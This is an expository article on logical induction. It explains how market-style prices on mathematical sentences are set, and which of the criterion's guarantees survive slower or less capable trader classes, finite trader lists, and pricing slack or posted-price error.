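# Which logical induction guarantees survive weaker traders or approximate prices

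## What a logical inductor is and how its prices are set

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the method and gave an algorithm for it. The method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. The one condition on these prices is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this condition.

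Many properties follow from this condition. For example, if a computer can list a sequence of theorems quickly, their prices approach 1 well before their proofs are found. Two parts of the condition can be loosened: the set of strategies that the prices must withstand, and the precision with which the prices balance the trades. The properties do not all depend on these parts in the same way.

### Why ordinary probability does not fit

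Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would reasonably give a probability of about one tenth to the claim that it is a 7. But the digit is not random, and a long enough calculation would show whether the claim is true.

Probability theory cannot express this state of mind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then the claim is provable, so "1+1=2" implies it, and it must be at least as probable as "1+1=2". Yuan (2016) gives the general form of the problem in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. A coherent assignment gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, and once we take the axioms of a theory for granted, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth. So every theorem has probability 1 from the start, and further thought cannot change it.

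The usual defence of the probability laws, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that anyone whose odds break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person accepts at their own odds and that together lose money however things turn out. But a bookmaker can also build a Dutch book from a single logical fact that the person doesn't know, so avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing every consequence of one's own beliefs. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells called for a weaker requirement. Logical induction supplies one by restricting the bookmakers to strategies that a computer can produce quickly and by allowing each a limited profit.

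### Shares, worlds and traders

On each day n, the market sets a rational price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Traders can buy or sell any number of shares at that day's price, including fractions of a share, and can sell shares they do not own.

A logical inductor receives evidence from a deductive process, a growing list of proved sentences. The list on day n is a finite set D_n, and sentences are never removed from it. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

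A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the logical connectives, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. This requirement is weak because simple equations, and sentences that open with a quantifier such as "there is an x", count as single blocks with no inner structure. A world in which 1+1=2 is false therefore remains plausible until the proved sentences in D_n rule it out.

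A trader is a rule that outputs buy and sell orders each day. The orders are formulas, which give the number of shares in terms of the prices on that day and all earlier days, with a negative number for a sale. They may combine prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and the safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x). All of these operations are continuous, so a small change in a price makes only a small change in the order. If a trader buys T shares of φ on day n, its net worth in a world W changes by

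T · (W(φ) − P_n(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 or 0.

One of the paper's examples is a trader that compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation. Whenever the prices differ by δ, the trader buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one, regardless of what φ means. A share of either sentence has the same value in every plausible world, so the trader is certain to gain δ².

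The trader class is the set of traders that the prices must withstand. For Garrabrant and colleagues, it consists of all traders for which a computer can write out the formulas for day n in time polynomial in n. This time limit covers only writing the formulas. A trader does not have to compute the prices that go into them, which may take far longer.

### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share every day. Let t be the day the sentence enters the list of proved sentences. Before day t, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it spent. From day t on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, 50 cents more than the trader paid for it. If t is 100, the trader's net worth is never below −$49.50 in any plausible world, and by day 1,000 it is $500 in all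 of them. The settlement delay is the time between buying a share and the day its value becomes the same in all plausible worlds. For the first share here, it is 99 days.

Under the general definition, a trader exploits the market if the set of its net worths, over every day n and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

A trader exploits the market only if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and keeps going. It profits on each batch, but the amount at risk grows without limit, so it does not count as an exploiter. Gains can be unbounded even if no share ever pays out, because high values in some plausible worlds are enough. For example, suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable although neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten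 shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, the holding is worth at least $10 in every plausible world, though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved. A trader that could repeat this purchase indefinitely would exploit the market.

The logical induction criterion requires that no trader in the class exploit the market. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues state this as the condition that if a trader's worst plausible net worth is bounded below, then its best plausible net worth is bounded above. The class is limited to polynomial-time traders for convenience, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that this choice is not crucial to the definition.

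The criterion concerns only the long run, and so do the guarantees that follow from it. A logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to zero on day 23, because a trader can make only a finite profit from a single bad day. Limit guarantees describe P_∞(φ), the price that a sentence φ settles at as time goes to infinity. Timely guarantees describe the price of the nth sentence of a sequence on day n.

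A procedure that prices every sentence at 0 until a proof appears, and at 1 afterwards, gets all theorems right in the limit but never anticipates a proof. Timely guarantees rule out such a procedure. They apply to sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … that a computer can write out in polynomial time, even if deciding whether φ_n is true takes far longer. Several of them also use a weighting, a rule that sets how much each sentence in the sequence counts and that may depend on the prices.

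The table lists the main guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues derive. "The theory" means the axioms whose consequences the deductive process gradually reveals.

| Guarantee | What it says | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence settles at a limit. | Limit |
| Limit coherence | The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem the value 1. | Limit |
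| Non-dogmatism | A sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. | Limit |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | If a computer can enumerate a list of sentences and the whole list is consistent with the theory, a single positive number lies below all their limiting prices. | Limit |
| Occam bounds | The limiting price of an unrefuted sentence is at least a constant times 2^(-κ), where κ measures the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. | Limit |
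| Domination of the universal semimeasure | On strings of bits about which the theory is silent, the limiting prices are at least a constant times the probabilities of Ray Solomonoff's idealised predictor. | Limit |
| Provability induction | If every φ_n is a theorem, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. | Timely |
| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | If the φ_n are true with frequency p under every weighting that the traders could use, P_n(φ_n) tends to p. | Timely |
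| Recurring unbiasedness | For decidable sentences, the weighted average of price minus truth value comes back arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. | Timely |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | The same average converges to 0 if the weighting leaves enough time between sentences to work out the earlier answers. | Timely |
| Introspection | Prices of sentences about the market's own current prices become accurate. | Timely |
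| Paradox resistance | If φ_n is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, that price tends to p. | Timely |
| No expected net update | Today's price approaches today's expectation of a later price. | Timely |
| Self-trust | Roughly, on the supposition that a later price will exceed p, the current probability is at least about p. | Timely |
| Closure under conditioning | The conditional prices given ψ form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. | Whole market |

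### The algorithm

For every deductive process, a computer can produce prices that meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that merges all the traders in the class into one and each day sets prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm needs a list that contains every polynomial-time trader, but no program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore enumerates all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and uses the polynomial as a time limit. For the kth pair, it runs the program on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid set of orders for day n in time, trader k places those orders. If not, trader k does nothing that day. Every trader on the list then runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time trader appears at least once. Trader k starts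 on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. Missing the first few days changes a trader's net worth by a bounded amount, so a trader that would exploit the market without the delay still exploits it.

Some traders on the list would run up unlimited debts, and their losses could hide another trader's gains in the merged total. A subroutine called the budgeter therefore takes a trader and a whole number b and produces a version that never falls below −b dollars in any plausible world. If the original trader had already fallen to −b or lower in some plausible world on an earlier day, the budgeted version makes no more trades. Otherwise, the budgeter scales down all of the day's orders, if necessary, until their possible loss in each plausible world is no more than the money left there. For example, if b = 10 and the trader's net worth in some world is −$7, it has $3 left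 to lose there, so orders that could lose $6 in that world are halved.

A trader whose orders the budgeter shrinks would otherwise have gone below −b, so the shrunken trade is its last. This doesn't harm exploiters, because an exploiter's losses are bounded by definition, so the budgeter never changes its trades if b is large enough. The budgeter is also the only subroutine that uses the list of proved sentences, which it needs to determine which worlds are still plausible.

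The merged trader, called the trading firm, adds up the orders of every trader k on every budget b, each multiplied by 2^(-k-b). These weights sum to 1. The sum over budgets is infinite, but budgets above a certain size don't change the orders, so the remaining terms can be combined into one.

If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the firm. Suppose trader k does it on budget b, and let X be its net worth in some plausible world. The firm holds a fraction 2^(-k-b) of that position. Each of the other budgeted traders can lose at most its own budget, so together they cost the firm at most the sum of b' · 2^(-k'-b') over all k' and b', which equals 2. The firm's net worth is therefore at least

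2^(-k-b) · X − 2.

If X has no upper bound, neither does the firm's net worth, and the firm never loses more than $2. So it is enough to find prices that the firm, a single trader, cannot exploit.

**Setting the prices.** The last subroutine, the market maker, receives the firm's orders for day n as formulas that depend on that day's prices, and it must then find prices that suit those orders. If the orders could jump as prices changed, there might be no suitable prices. For example, let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and suppose a trader buys one share of χ below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above. The trader buys when χ is true and sells when it is false, so it trades at a profit whatever the price. A continuous trader would have to pass gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it would do neither.

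With many sentences the argument needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The firm's orders on day n involve finitely many sentences, so a list of possible prices for them is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take the map that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

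new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ bought)).

Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the map is continuous because the orders are, so it has a fixed point. At that point, the price of any φ the firm buys must be 1 and the price of any φ it sells must be 0, since otherwise the map would change the price. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the firm can't profit from these trades in any world, plausible or not.

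For example, with only one sentence to price, if the firm buys 0.6 − v shares at price v, the map sends every price to $0.60, where the firm does not trade. If it buys one share at any price, the only fixed point is $1.

The fixed point may have irrational coordinates, and the theorem doesn't give a method for finding it. But the firm's greatest possible gain varies continuously with the prices, so there are rational prices nearby at which that gain is at most 2^(-n). The market maker goes through all finite lists of rational prices, computes the gain for each combination of truth values of the sentences involved, and stops at the first list for which no gain exceeds 2^(-n). Sentences that don't appear in the firm's orders get price 0 for the day.

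The firm can gain at most e_n, the pricing slack, from day n's trades in any world. The algorithm keeps e_n at or below 2^(-n), so the running total E_n stays below 1. The firm's net worth therefore never exceeds $1, so the firm does not exploit the market, and by the argument above, neither does any efficient trader. Any fixed bound on E_n would suffice here, and the schedule 2^(-n) is one convenient way to get it.

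The same inequality limits what each trader can earn. Since 2^(-k-b) · X − 2 is less than 1, the net worth X of trader k on budget b stays below 3 · 2^(k+b) in every plausible world. For the fifth trader on a budget of $3, the ceiling is $768, and it doubles with each subsequent trader. A pattern that only a late trader detects can therefore go uncorrected for a very long time. Convergence is also slow for a more fundamental reason. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for a theory able to describe computations, no computable function gives, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays within a given distance of 1. Such a function would yield a test for provability, and no such test exists.

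### Finding out what a guarantee needs

The guarantees come from an informal argument rather than being built into the algorithm. If the prices fail to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can detect, a trader using that method can profit from the failure. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument precise case by case. In their direct proofs, they assume that a guarantee fails by some margin and construct a trader that repeatedly profits from that margin. They then check that the trader's orders are continuous, that a computer can write them out in polynomial time, and that its losses are bounded. Such a trader would exploit the market, which the criterion forbids.

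What a guarantee needs depends on the trader that would profit if it failed. That trader may have to read past prices, sell shares it does not own, or keep track of which of its earlier bets have settled, and a weaker trader class might lack any of these abilities. If the weaker class contains the trader, the proof still works. If not, the guarantee is in doubt but may still hold, because a different trader in the class might also profit from its failure. Showing that the guarantee fails requires a sequence of prices that violates it but that no trader in the weaker class can exploit. With looser prices, the proof depends on whether the original trader would earn more than the pricing slack allows.

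## Slower traders and traders that lack an ability

A trader class can be weaker than the original because its traders have less time to write their orders, or because they lack an ability the original traders have, such as looking up last week's prices. A lower time limit mostly delays the guarantees, because the limit still grows from day to day. A trader limited to n² steps on day n has 10,000 steps on day 100 and a million on day 1,000, so a computation that is too long for it today will fit on some later day. A missing ability can remove a guarantee permanently, because a trader that can't look up old prices on day 2 still can't on day 1,000.

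Prices that withstand a class of traders trivially withstand every subclass, so every logical inductor in the original sense withstands quadratic-time traders. The useful results are in the other direction, from prices that withstand few traders to prices that withstand many.

### Reading the market on fewer days

A logical inductor in the original sense withstands all polynomial-time traders. If we look at its prices and the list of proved sentences only on days 2^(2^n) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), we get a new market whose nth day is day 2^(2^n) of the old one. This new market is a logical inductor against exponential-time traders, which may take up to c · 2^(n^c) steps on day n for some constant c.

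The proof turns any exponential-time trader T that exploits the new market into a polynomial-time trader T′ that exploits the old one. On day N, T′ checks whether N equals 2^(2^n) for some n. If not, it places no orders. If so, it runs the program for T on input n and places the resulting orders, after replacing every reference to a price on new day i with a reference to the price on old day 2^(2^i).

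On day N = 2^(2^n), running T takes at most c · 2^(n^c) steps. For any c, 2^n eventually overtakes n^c, and from then on 2^(n^c) is smaller than N. If c is 3, this happens at n = 10. Rewriting the price references adds only a polynomial amount of work, so T′ is a polynomial-time trader.

T′ also has the same profits as T. Its holdings don't change between its trading days. The list of proved sentences may grow during that time, but this only removes plausible worlds, so T′ never reaches a net worth that T did not have, apart from the zero before its first trade. The net worths of T′ are therefore bounded below but not above, and T′ exploits the old market. But the old market is a logical inductor, so T cannot exist.

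The argument works for 2^(2^n) and for any other schedule that meets two conditions. The weaker traders must be able to recognise the scheduled days, and their time limit on the nth scheduled day must be long enough for the work that the stronger traders may do on day n. For any fixed computable time limit, a sparse enough schedule meets both conditions.

No schedule works for all computable traders at once. Suppose the theory can describe the market's own computation, and let χ_n be the version of χ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader with no time limit can compute that price before ordering, then buy one share of χ_n if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The continuity rule does not prevent this, because the order is a fixed number that does not refer to the price. The trader gains at least 50 cents once χ_n settles, and if it waits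 for that before trading again, it never risks more than 50 cents, so it exploits the market. Such a trader exists for every computable market, so some time limit on traders is necessary.

### Quadratic-time traders

The same argument also shows how much a market loses when its traders are slower. Suppose that the prices withstand only quadratic-time traders, which take at most c · n² + c steps on day n for some constant c. The logical induction algorithm can produce such prices if it lists pairs of programs and constants instead of programs and polynomials. When read only on days 2^n, these prices withstand all polynomial-time traders.

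To see this, suppose that a polynomial-time trader exploits the prices on days 2^n. A quadratic-time trader can copy it by running its program for day n on day 2^n, when the quadratic limit allows about (2^n)² = 4^n steps, which outgrows every polynomial. For example, a trader that needs n^10 steps stays within the limit from n = 23 onwards. The copy can skip the finitely many days on which the program would exceed the limit, since this changes its net worth by only a bounded amount. The copy then exploits the full market, which contradicts the assumption that no quadratic-time trader can.

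A sparser schedule gives protection against stronger traders, as the table shows.

| Traders that the full market withstands | Days on which prices are read | Traders that those prices withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time | 2^(2^n) | Exponential-time |
| Quadratic-time | 2^n | Polynomial-time |
| Quadratic-time | n^(log₂ n), rounded up | Polynomial-time |
| Quadratic-time | n³ | Limited to slightly under n⁶ steps |

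To cover all polynomial-time traders, the schedule must grow faster than every polynomial, but it does not have to be exponential.

**Limit guarantees.** The prices on days 2^n form a logical inductor in the original sense, over the original deductive process sampled on the same days. The sampled process eventually outputs the same theorems, so all the limit guarantees hold for the limits of these prices. If the full sequence of prices converges, it has the same limits as this subsequence, so the guarantees hold for it too.

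For quadratic-time traders, the full sequence of prices does converge. The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove convergence writes 3n + 2 short equations on day n, which fits easily into quadratic time. Their trader for non-dogmatism is too slow, since by their estimate it needs roughly n³ log n steps to write its orders. But non-dogmatism is a limit guarantee, so the argument above shows that it still holds.

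**Timely guarantees** hold later. The original guarantees describe the price of the nth sentence on day n, but the weaker market is only guaranteed to satisfy them on day 2^n, which is day 1,048,576 for the 20th sentence. In guarantees about the market's own prices, the sentences must also change to refer to the price on day 2^n.

This delay is a worst case that covers every pattern a polynomial-time trader can detect. If a quadratic-time trader can already profit from a pattern on day n, the market has to learn it without the extra delay.

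### Good prices on some days only

A market can have good prices on a sparse schedule of days and still be a bad market. For example, a new market could use the nth set of prices from a logical inductor against exponential-time traders on day 2^(2^n), and on all other days price every sentence at $0 if the day number is even and at $1 if it is odd. Exponential-time traders still cannot exploit the scheduled prices, but no sentence's price converges over the full sequence.

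A very simple trader exploits the full market. On every even day outside the schedule, it buys one share of some sentence for $0 and sells it the next day for $1. The scheduled days are all even, so the share always sells for $1. The trader's net worth is never negative, and it gains $1 each time.

Limit guarantees are therefore inherited only if the full sequence converges. Quadratic-time traders ensure this convergence themselves because they can trade every day, including the days between the scheduled ones.

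### What the traders in the proofs can do

Waiting helps slow traders because their class contains a copy of the faster trader, but the copy needs every ability of the original. If the original looks up past prices, the copy must too, so a class of traders without memory contains neither, however sparse the schedule. The proofs of Garrabrant and colleagues rely on six main abilities.

**Reading past prices.** One trader buys a bundle of shares when it is too cheap and sells it after the price rises. The amount it buys depends on how cheap the bundle is that day, so to sell the same amount later, the trader has to look up the price on the day of purchase.

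**Tracking holdings.** The trader for convergence buys shares of a sentence when the price is low and sells them when it is high. If it holds H shares, it buys at most 1 − H and sells at most H, so its holdings stay between 0 and 1. Without this rule, its risks could grow without limit. Convergence is the guarantee most vulnerable if traders lack memory, because a price can oscillate forever and no such trader can exploit it.

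The formula for H depends on the whole trading history. The formula for today's holdings uses yesterday's holdings three times, so writing it out in full would triple its length each day. The notation for orders avoids this by letting a trader name an intermediate result and reuse it.

**Checking which shares have settled.** Profitable investments can still ruin a trader if they take longer and longer to settle. Suppose a trader spends $1 every day, and the dollar spent on day n returns $2 on day 4n. By day n, the trader has spent n dollars and received about n/2, so its debt grows without limit even though every investment doubles its money.

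To avoid this, the trader for pseudorandom frequencies never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Working out exactly which shares have settled may take too long, so the trader uses a cautious test. On day n, it checks each list of proved sentences up to that day for at most n steps, which takes on the order of n² steps per share. The test may detect a settled share late, but it never marks an open share as settled. A slower trader can spend fewer steps on the test and will detect settled shares later. A trader without access to the proved sentences cannot run the test.

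**Trading several sentences a day.** Suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true, but the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is lower than the limiting prices of φ and ψ combined. The trader for limit coherence buys "φ or ψ" and sells φ and ψ, all on the same day. A trader limited to one sentence a day could instead make the three trades on consecutive days, once the prices have almost stopped moving. This doesn't work for a timely guarantee, such as one that the prices of three sentences add up to 1 on day n, because the error may be gone on day n + 1, before the trader has traded all three.

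**Reacting steeply to small price changes.** Since orders must be continuous, the proofs replace a jump from zero shares to one with a ramp. The order is zero up to a threshold, rises linearly over a distance δ, and then stays at one share. A trader meant to correct a smaller mispricing needs a smaller δ, and therefore a steeper ramp.

If a rule capped the slope at one share per dollar, a trader could comply by multiplying its orders by δ. It would earn only δ times as much on each trade, but for a fixed δ the total would still grow without limit. The cap matters more when δ has to shrink from day to day. The reduced profits may then add up to a finite amount, which is not enough for exploitation.

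**Running other programs.** Many of the proofs use a lemma about repeatable investments. It applies to an efficiently computable list of small traders, one for each day. Trader k trades α_k shares in total, and its eventual profit is at least a fixed fraction ε of α_k in every world consistent with the theory. If a formula in the market's prices can express α_k, the lemma states that α_k tends to 0.

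The proof combines the small traders into one. On day n, the combined trader runs the programs of the first n traders. It counts an investment as open until it has verified that the profit is secure. It then multiplies the trades of trader k by

β_k = 1 − (the sum of β_i · α_i over all earlier traders i that are still open on day k),

after scaling every α down to at most 1. The open investments then never involve more than one share in total, so the combined trader can never be more than $1 in debt. Each investment that has become secure adds at least (ε/3) · β_k · α_k to its net worth. If α_k did not tend to 0, these gains would have no upper limit.

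A guarantee can survive the loss of an ability if another ability can replace it. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest limiting orders to piecewise-linear functions of the prices, which rules out multiplying two prices together. The convergence trader multiplies 1 − H by a ramp when it buys and H by another ramp when it sells. It could instead take the smaller of the two factors in each case. Its holdings would stay between 0 and 1, and the proof would still work. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest traders that never see the prices and instead receive random truth values, drawn according to each sentence's probability. Other restrictions limit money rather than computation, such as a cap on daily losses.

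### Why polynomial time is convenient

A proof often builds a new trader out of existing ones, and the new trader must belong to the same class. Four closure conditions cover the constructions above:

- A trader can store any fixed numbers and can behave differently on finitely many days.
- It can repeat its calculations for all earlier days, which it needs to do to reconstruct its holdings.
- It can run n traders on day n if a single polynomial limits the time of all of them.
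- It can work through a sequence of sentences faster, for example by dealing with sentence n² on day n.

Polynomial time meets all four conditions. If each of n traders takes n^c steps, running them all takes about n^(c+1) steps, still polynomial. Because of the last condition, checking the nth sentence on day n is a harmless convention. If a computer can write out φ_n in polynomial time, it can do the same for φ_(2n) or φ_(n²), so the timely guarantees apply to those sequences too.

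Quadratic time meets only the first condition in general. Running n quadratic-time traders can take n³ steps, and writing out sentence n² can take n⁴ steps. Some constructions still fit within quadratic time after careful rewriting, but others work only on the slower calendar.

Garrabrant and colleagues give these closure properties as their reason for choosing polynomial time. They remark that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and that a market built from linear-time traders would lose some of the guarantees. This is compatible with the result for days 2^n, because the weaker market can fail a guarantee for day n and still satisfy the corresponding one for day 2^n. But getting that later price requires running the market for 2^n days, so using less computation per day does not necessarily reduce the total computation needed for good probabilities.

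### Finite lists of traders

Suppose the prices only have to withstand a hundred hand-written strategies, each of which runs in polynomial time and trades in a fixed, finite set of sentences. Then there are infinitely many theorems that none of these strategies ever trades. Let τ be one of them. Take a true logical inductor and change only the price of τ, to 50 cents every day.

No strategy on the list can exploit the changed market. A strategy may use the price of τ, but that price is always 50 cents, so it can be replaced with the constant 1/2. This gives a polynomial-time trader that makes the same trades at the same prices in the original market, which it cannot exploit. The price of τ therefore stays at 50 cents forever, although τ is a theorem. The price is wrong every day, so reading the market on fewer days does not help.

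Strategies that trade in infinitely many sentences can do better. A single trader that buys every proved sentence whose price is still too low can push the price of every theorem towards 1. But it trades only after a proof has appeared, so it does not make prices rise before then.

The trading firm is a single trader, so a small number of traders is not in itself the obstacle. The firm runs all the programs on an endless list, including those that detect patterns nobody thought of when the market began. A fixed set of strategies can never add such programs.

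## How much pricing error the guarantees tolerate

The logical induction algorithm allows a pricing slack of 2^(-n) dollars on day n, and its prices still fully meet the logical induction criterion. All the guarantees follow from that criterion, so none of them needs an exact fixed point.

Other schedules are fine too, as long as the total slack E_n stays bounded. For example, with a slack of 1/n² on day n, the total never exceeds $1.65. Even a slack of a million dollars on day 23 and 2^(-n) on every other day would work.

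### A cap on each trader's gains

The original slack keeps the net worth X of trader k on budget b below 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. The 3 is the sum of the $1 limit on total slack and the $2 that the other budgeted traders can cost the firm. For any other schedule, the same lemmas from Garrabrant and colleagues give, in every world that is plausible on day n,

X ≤ 2^(k+b) · (E_n + 2).

For the tenth trader on a budget of $1, the factor 2^(k+b) is 2,048. The table shows its cap under several schedules.

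| Slack on day n | Cap on day 1 million | Cap on day 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fixed points) | $4,096 | $4,096 |
| 2^(-n) | $6,144 | $6,144 |
| 1/n² | $7,465 | $7,465 |
| 1/n | $33,572 | $47,719 |
| One millionth of a dollar | $6,144 | $2,052,096 |

Using exact fixed points would lower the original cap by only a third. The remaining $4,096 comes from the other traders' budgets, and more precise prices cannot reduce it.

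With a slack of 1/n, the total grows without limit, but slowly enough that the cap on a trader's average daily profit tends to 0. With a constant slack of one millionth of a dollar, the cap approaches 2^(k+b) millionths of a dollar a day. That is 32 millionths for k + b = 5, about a fifth of a cent for k + b = 11, and $1.05 for k + b = 20. A trader that buys or sells one share a day cannot gain more than $1 a day, so the cap does not restrict it when k + b is 20 or more.

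Traders with larger orders are a different matter. The cap is a sum of money, and a polynomial-time trader can order 2^n shares on day n, since that number has only n + 1 binary digits. Suppose trader k buys 2^n shares of an already proved theorem every day. It risks nothing, so even the $1 budget leaves its orders unchanged. On day n alone it gains 2^n times the amount by which the price falls short of $1, so the cap implies

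1 − price ≤ 2^(k+1-n) · (E_n + 2).

Under constant slack, E_n grows only in proportion to n, and the price still tends to $1 very quickly. Constant slack therefore does little harm where a trader can profit without risk. It weakens the market against strategies that must risk money, because a limited budget stops those traders from scaling up their orders.

### Infinite total slack

If the total slack is infinite, a market can respect the slack every day and still be open to exploitation. To construct such a market, take any computable schedule of slacks e_n with an infinite total, and a sentence φ that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Each day, add an extra order for e_n shares of φ to the firm's orders. Then choose prices at which the firm and the extra order together cannot gain anything in any world. In each world W, the firm's own gain is at most what the extra order loses:

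firm's gain ≤ e_n · (P_n(φ) − W(φ)).

The right-hand side never exceeds e_n, so these prices respect the slack.

In worlds where φ is true, the firm loses at least e_n · (1 − P_n(φ)) a day. At least one such world stays plausible forever, because the theory does not refute φ, and the firm's net worth in that world cannot fall below −$2. If the price of φ stayed at or below 75 cents, the firm would lose at least a quarter of e_n every day, and these losses would add up to infinity. The price must therefore eventually rise above 75 cents. With a slack of one millionth of a dollar a day, it does so within about 8 million days.

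After that, the extra order becomes a sale of e_n shares. The firm then loses at least e_n · P_n(φ) a day in worlds where φ is false, so by the same argument the price must fall below 25 cents. Switching repeatedly between buying and selling makes the price swing forever. The convergence trader of Garrabrant and colleagues profits from each swing while holding at most one share, so it exploits the market.

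Exact balance may require irrational prices, but a computer can carry out a slightly modified construction. It halves the extra order and allows the firm and the order a joint gain of up to e_n/2 or 2^(-n), whichever is smaller. These allowances total less than $1, too little to stop the swings.

Some markets with a loose schedule are still logical inductors. For example, the original algorithm's prices also satisfy every looser schedule. But the slack condition alone guarantees the logical induction criterion only if the total slack is finite.

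### Small errors in the posted prices

Posted-price error is the distance between the posted prices and those of a true logical inductor. It differs from slack, which is an amount of money. How far slack lets prices move depends on the size of the orders. In an earlier example, the firm buys 0.6 − v shares of a sentence at price v, so its order is zero at 60 cents. A slack of 1 cent allows prices from about 57.6 to 61.6 cents. If the orders were a hundred times smaller, the same slack would allow every price from $0 to $1. If they were a hundred times larger, the price could differ from 60 cents by at most about a fortieth of a cent.

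A small posted-price error can break the criterion. Let τ be a theorem whose proof appears on day 1, and suppose a logical inductor always prices τ at $1. Any logical inductor can be changed to do this and remain a logical inductor, because nobody can gain or lose by trading τ at that price. Now suppose the price of τ on day n is lowered to 1 − 1/n and nothing else changes. A trader that buys one share of τ a day never loses money, and its total profit after n days is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n dollars. This profit reaches about $14 after a million days and $20 after some 270 million days, but it has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

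Making the error shrink faster does not help much. At a price of 1 − 1/n², a trader can buy n shares on day n and again gain 1/n dollars that day. At 1 − 2^(-n), it can buy 2^n shares and gain $1 each day. A finite total is enough for slack but not for posted-price error, because traders can multiply a posted-price error by placing larger orders.

The market that prices τ at 1 − 1/n has very large slack. Suppose the trader that buys 2^n shares on day n is tenth on the list. On day 50, τ is underpriced by only 2 cents, but the cap on gains implies that the total slack is already at least $10 billion.

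Yet almost all the guarantees still hold for this market. Its limiting prices are exactly those of the original inductor, so the limit guarantees still hold. Garrabrant and colleagues count a timely guarantee as satisfied if the error in the prices tends to zero, however slowly, so an additional error of 1/n makes no difference. Closure under conditioning is an exception, because it asserts that the conditional prices meet the logical induction criterion itself.

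The guarantees about averages need one more step. Suppose the posted-price error on day i is at most η_i, which tends to 0, and a weighting assigns weights w_i between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum. The error changes the weighted average of price minus truth value by at most

(w_1 η_1 + … + w_n η_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n).

For any ε > 0, only finitely many of the η_i exceed ε. Their contribution to the numerator is bounded while the denominator grows without limit, so the fraction eventually falls below 2ε.

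This argument assumes that the weights do not change along with the prices. That is no problem in the example, because the error follows the simple rule 1/n, which any weighting can correct for. An error without such a rule can do real damage. Suppose that each φ_n is true about one time in ten, without a pattern that any trader can detect, so that its price tends to 10 cents. A slow market could compute whether φ_n is true, and then post τ at 1 − 2^(-n) if it is and at $1 if it is not. Consider the weighting

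w_n = 2^n · (1 − price of τ on day n).

The weighting formula equals 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. The sentences it selects are all true but cost about 10 cents each, so prices are biased by about 90 cents under this permitted weighting, even though no posted price is off by more than 2^(-n). Traders can use the same formula to buy only true sentences.

A guarantee whose weightings depend on prices survives a vanishing error in the posted prices if the weightings use the true inductor's prices or if traders can calculate the error.

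### Steep orders need precise prices

The formula 2^n · (1 − price of τ) changes by one whole unit when the price of τ changes by 2^(-n). A trader whose orders react this steeply can profit from price differences too small for other traders to exploit, so the market maker has to set its prices more precisely.

Suppose the firm's orders on day n involve N sentences and never exceed M shares of any of them. Suppose also that moving every price by at most η changes each order by at most L · η shares. If the market maker posts prices within η of an exact fixed point, the firm's gain in any world is at most

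N · (L + M) · η.

The term with L comes from the change in the orders, since each additional share gains at most $1. The term with M comes from the orders at the fixed point, which now trade at prices up to η more favourable. Choosing η = e_n / (N · (L + M)) is enough to keep the slack at e_n.

For example, suppose the firm trades ten sentences, and each order is for at most one share and can go from zero to one share over a price change of 1 cent, so L is 100. On day 20, the original slack is about one millionth of a dollar, and the formula requires prices within about a billionth of a dollar of the fixed point. With a slack of 1/n², which is 1/400 of a dollar on that day, prices within about 2.5 millionths of a dollar would be accurate enough.

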